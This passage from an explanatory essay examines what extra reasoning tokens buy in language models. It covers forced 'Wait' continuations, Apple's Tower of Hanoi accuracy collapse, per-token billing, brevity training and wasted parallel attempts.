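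$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s^2}} \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\pi^2$$

This is highest when $s = d$. If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, more spread helps at first because some answers land closer to the best one. Beyond that point, more and more answers overshoot it or land far away. If the typical answer is already right, any extra spread does harm. Ghosal and colleagues found that continuing the reasoning made the answers more varied. As the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 6,136, the entropy of the smallest model's answers, a measure of their variety, rose from 0.23 to 2.79.

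They infer that the early gain is an illusion produced by randomness, not better reasoning, but this doesn't follow, because the bell-shaped reward gives partial credit for answers near the right one and the math test gives none. To raise accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3%, the extra text had to correct at least 29% of the model's wrong answers, even if it spoiled no right ones. The answers are numbers, and random scatter would be unlikely to hit the right one that often. A better explanation is that a little extra checking caught real mistakes. The spread of answers is a more convincing account of the later decline.

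Ghosal and colleagues also used the same number of tokens for independent attempts and took a majority vote of the answers. 16,000 tokens are enough for about 41 attempts at the model's usual length. Voting raised accuracy about 10 points above that of a single trace, whereas using the tokens on repeated "Wait" lowered it by about 12.

This is good advice for problems that a model can usually solve in a few hundred tokens. It doesn't apply to problems that need a longer chain than any single attempt contains, since voting can't supply the missing steps. The experiment also forced the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped. A model trained to use a large token budget might make better use of the extra tokens.

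The decline isn't inevitable either. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, suspected that earlier failed attempts distract the model. They also used "Wait" to make small distilled models continue, but they restricted which earlier text the model could use. Their software always kept the stored activations for the question and the first stretch of reasoning, plus those for the shortest later stretch so far. If the later stretches had 400, 300, 400 and 250 tokens, for example, it would keep the first of these, replace it with the second, discard the third, and then replace the second with the fourth.

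With this method, accuracy stayed fairly stable over many continuations and was higher than with ordinary generation. Two runs with the same number of stretches can therefore end very differently, depending on which earlier text the model can still use. This is hard to explain if the number of tokens is what matters.

Metel and colleagues chose the shortest stretches because several earlier studies had found that shorter answers are right more often. The proposed explanation is that a model finishes quickly when it is on the right track and keeps trying to recover when it starts badly. So a long trace often means that the problem is harder than others or, when compared with other attempts at the same problem, that the attempt went wrong.

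### The collapse on Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that reasoning traces can stop getting longer as problems get harder comes from "The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 Apple paper. It tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the solution longer without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move.

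On the easiest versions, ordinary models roughly matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on moderately difficult versions. Beyond a certain difficulty they failed completely, which the paper called an accuracy collapse. Their traces had grown longer with difficulty until then, but now got shorter, even though the models had tokens left.

The shrinking traces don't rule out a link between tokens and effort, since people also spend less time on a problem once they give up. They show that a short trace can mean either an easy problem or a hopeless one. The models also left much of their token budget unused, which suggests that a lack of tokens wasn't their only limitation.

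Critics replied that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could output. Moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 moves for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At ten tokens per move, the solution for fifteen disks would take more than 300,000 tokens. Describing the method and stopping is arguably a sensible response, but a simulator that checks moves counts it as a failure. This reply explains failures on the largest puzzles, but not on puzzles whose solutions would have fitted.

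Another reply is that the models had no tools. A program of a few lines can print every move, so a model that can write and run one doesn't need to list the moves itself. That is a fair point about what reasoning models can do in practice, but a run with tools would test whether a model can write the method as a program. Apple tested whether the models could carry out the method in their own text, which is closer to the premise about tokens.

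Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue." He added that it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results, but he did not report a new experiment. Subbarao Kambhampati told the magazine that Apple had exposed the models' *inference horizon*, which is how far their training lets them follow steps. Newer models seem to have extended it, though unevenly.

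Both may be right about the newer models. Reasoning models have since solved open research problems, so the levels at which the 2025 models collapsed are a poor guide to current ones. In *GIM*, token use kept rising up to the hardest tasks, which suggests that traces may now shrink less often when a problem is out of reach. Those tasks aren't long puzzles, though, and the figures average over many models.

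### What a token budget buys

How people should use this evidence depends partly on what they think tokens are. The table lists the advice that would follow from three views. The last view is that the trace is only extra prompt text, as Kambhampati and colleagues suggest. On that view, it matters which text the model writes but not how much.

| Decision | Tokens measure thinking | Tokens measure only computation | Only the choice of text matters |
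|---|---|---|---|
| How large a budget to set | as large as the user can afford | as large as still improves results | enough for the text that works |
| Whether to stop early | no, it cuts thinking short | yes, once the answer is stable | yes, once the text has had its effect |
| What a price per token pays for | thought | machine time | text that may be padding |
| Whether to reward short traces | no, it discourages care | yes, if accuracy holds | yes, if the useful text survives |
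| When to run parallel attempts | when several thinkers would help | when they beat one longer trace at the same cost | when a different text might work |

The middle view best fits the evidence on token counts. Some tokens carry steps the model needs, but a token count gives equal weight to repetition and to text written after the answer is settled. Someone can therefore accept that generating a trace is sometimes thinking and still reject the first column.

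**Budgets.** The cost of a higher reasoning setting is easy to measure, but the benefit has to be tested for each kind of task. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of the runs it examined, and over 99% for several of the most advanced models. When GPT-5.5 answered graduate-level science questions, the share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next setting up. The study found that raising the setting often brings only small gains in accuracy. It recommends heavy reasoning where it measurably improves results, and not for tasks such as lookup or reformatting.

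Features that have little to do with a task can also raise its cost. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when one option was selected by default as when none was. The study suggests that the model may have used the extra tokens to consider the default. That may have been sensible, but a customer who saw only the token count could easily conclude that the decision itself was harder.

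A fixed token limit doesn't distinguish between a model that has finished and one that is halfway through a calculation. A better rule is to stop the model once its answer is no longer changing. Boppana and colleagues used probes to stop R1 early in this way, which saved many of its tokens. The rule requires either reading the model's activations or repeatedly forcing it to answer, so customers of closed models mostly have to rely on the provider's effort settings.

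OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all bill reasoning tokens at the same rate as the visible answer, according to *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets*, a consultancy's guide (Laurent, 2026). This is a reasonable way to charge for machine time, because the provider has to run the network for every token whether or not it helps, but not for thought, because a customer pays as much for a repeated check as for the step that solves the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues also mention concerns about auditing, because customers can't count the tokens in traces they pay for but can't see. If providers charged for each solved task instead, they would bear the cost of tokens that don't help and have more reason to remove them, but someone would have to decide when a task is solved.

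**Rewarding short traces.** Small models can often write less without losing much accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" less likely in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. This saved about 1,000 tokens per response, and accuracy dropped little at any of five difficulty levels.

Training a model to be brief is riskier than filtering a few words. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that "efficient reasoning" methods, which shorten traces, over-train the model on one range of problems. If they are right, the model may write too little on problems outside that range. The results on serial problems make this worrying, because a model that skips a step it can't do in a single pass will get the answer wrong. A reward for brevity is safest when it applies only to correct answers and the training problems include some that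 need long traces.

When a program can check the result, many short attempts run in parallel can use fewer tokens than one long attempt. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared the two on formal proofs, which software can verify. With one full reasoning trace per problem, a model proved 34.8% of the theorems in the MiniF2F collection and used about 744,000 tokens in total. With several attempts per problem and no separate trace, it proved 36.4% with about 190,000 tokens. On the harder ProofNet collection, it proved 5.5% with traces and 6.9% without, and the attempts without traces again used about a quarter of the tokens. These gains depend on the checker, since without one the user wouldn't know which attempt had succeeded.

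Parallel attempts can be wasteful too. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, looked at what happens when every question in a test gets the same number of attempts. They defined $N^*_x$ as the smallest number of attempts that gives the best accuracy on question $x$, and $N^*_D$ as the smallest number that gives the best accuracy on the whole test. The share of the budget that a question needs is then:

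$$U_x = \frac{N^*_x}{N^*_D}$$

They calculated the average share for 84 combinations of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, seven tests and three ways of selecting an answer. In 79 of these combinations the average was below 1, and in 78 it was below one half, so more than half of the attempts were usually redundant. For Qwen3-4B with majority voting on the MATH500 test, the average was 0.06, which means that with a shared budget of 100 attempts, the average question would have needed six.

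A minority of questions causes most of the waste. The right answer to these questions wins the vote only after many attempts, which raises the best number of attempts for the whole test. Extra attempts make no difference on questions that the model always or never gets right, and they lower the chance of a right answer where the model's most common answer is wrong. The definition somewhat overstates the waste in practice, because it counts a question that the model never gets right as needing only one attempt, and nobody knows in advance which questions those are.

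Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small predictor to estimate the right number of attempts from the model's activations for the question. It used the budget three to six times as efficiently on average. In the full system, it cut waiting time and memory use by more than half, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. Before the model had written any tokens, its activations evidently contained a usable estimate of how many attempts to make.
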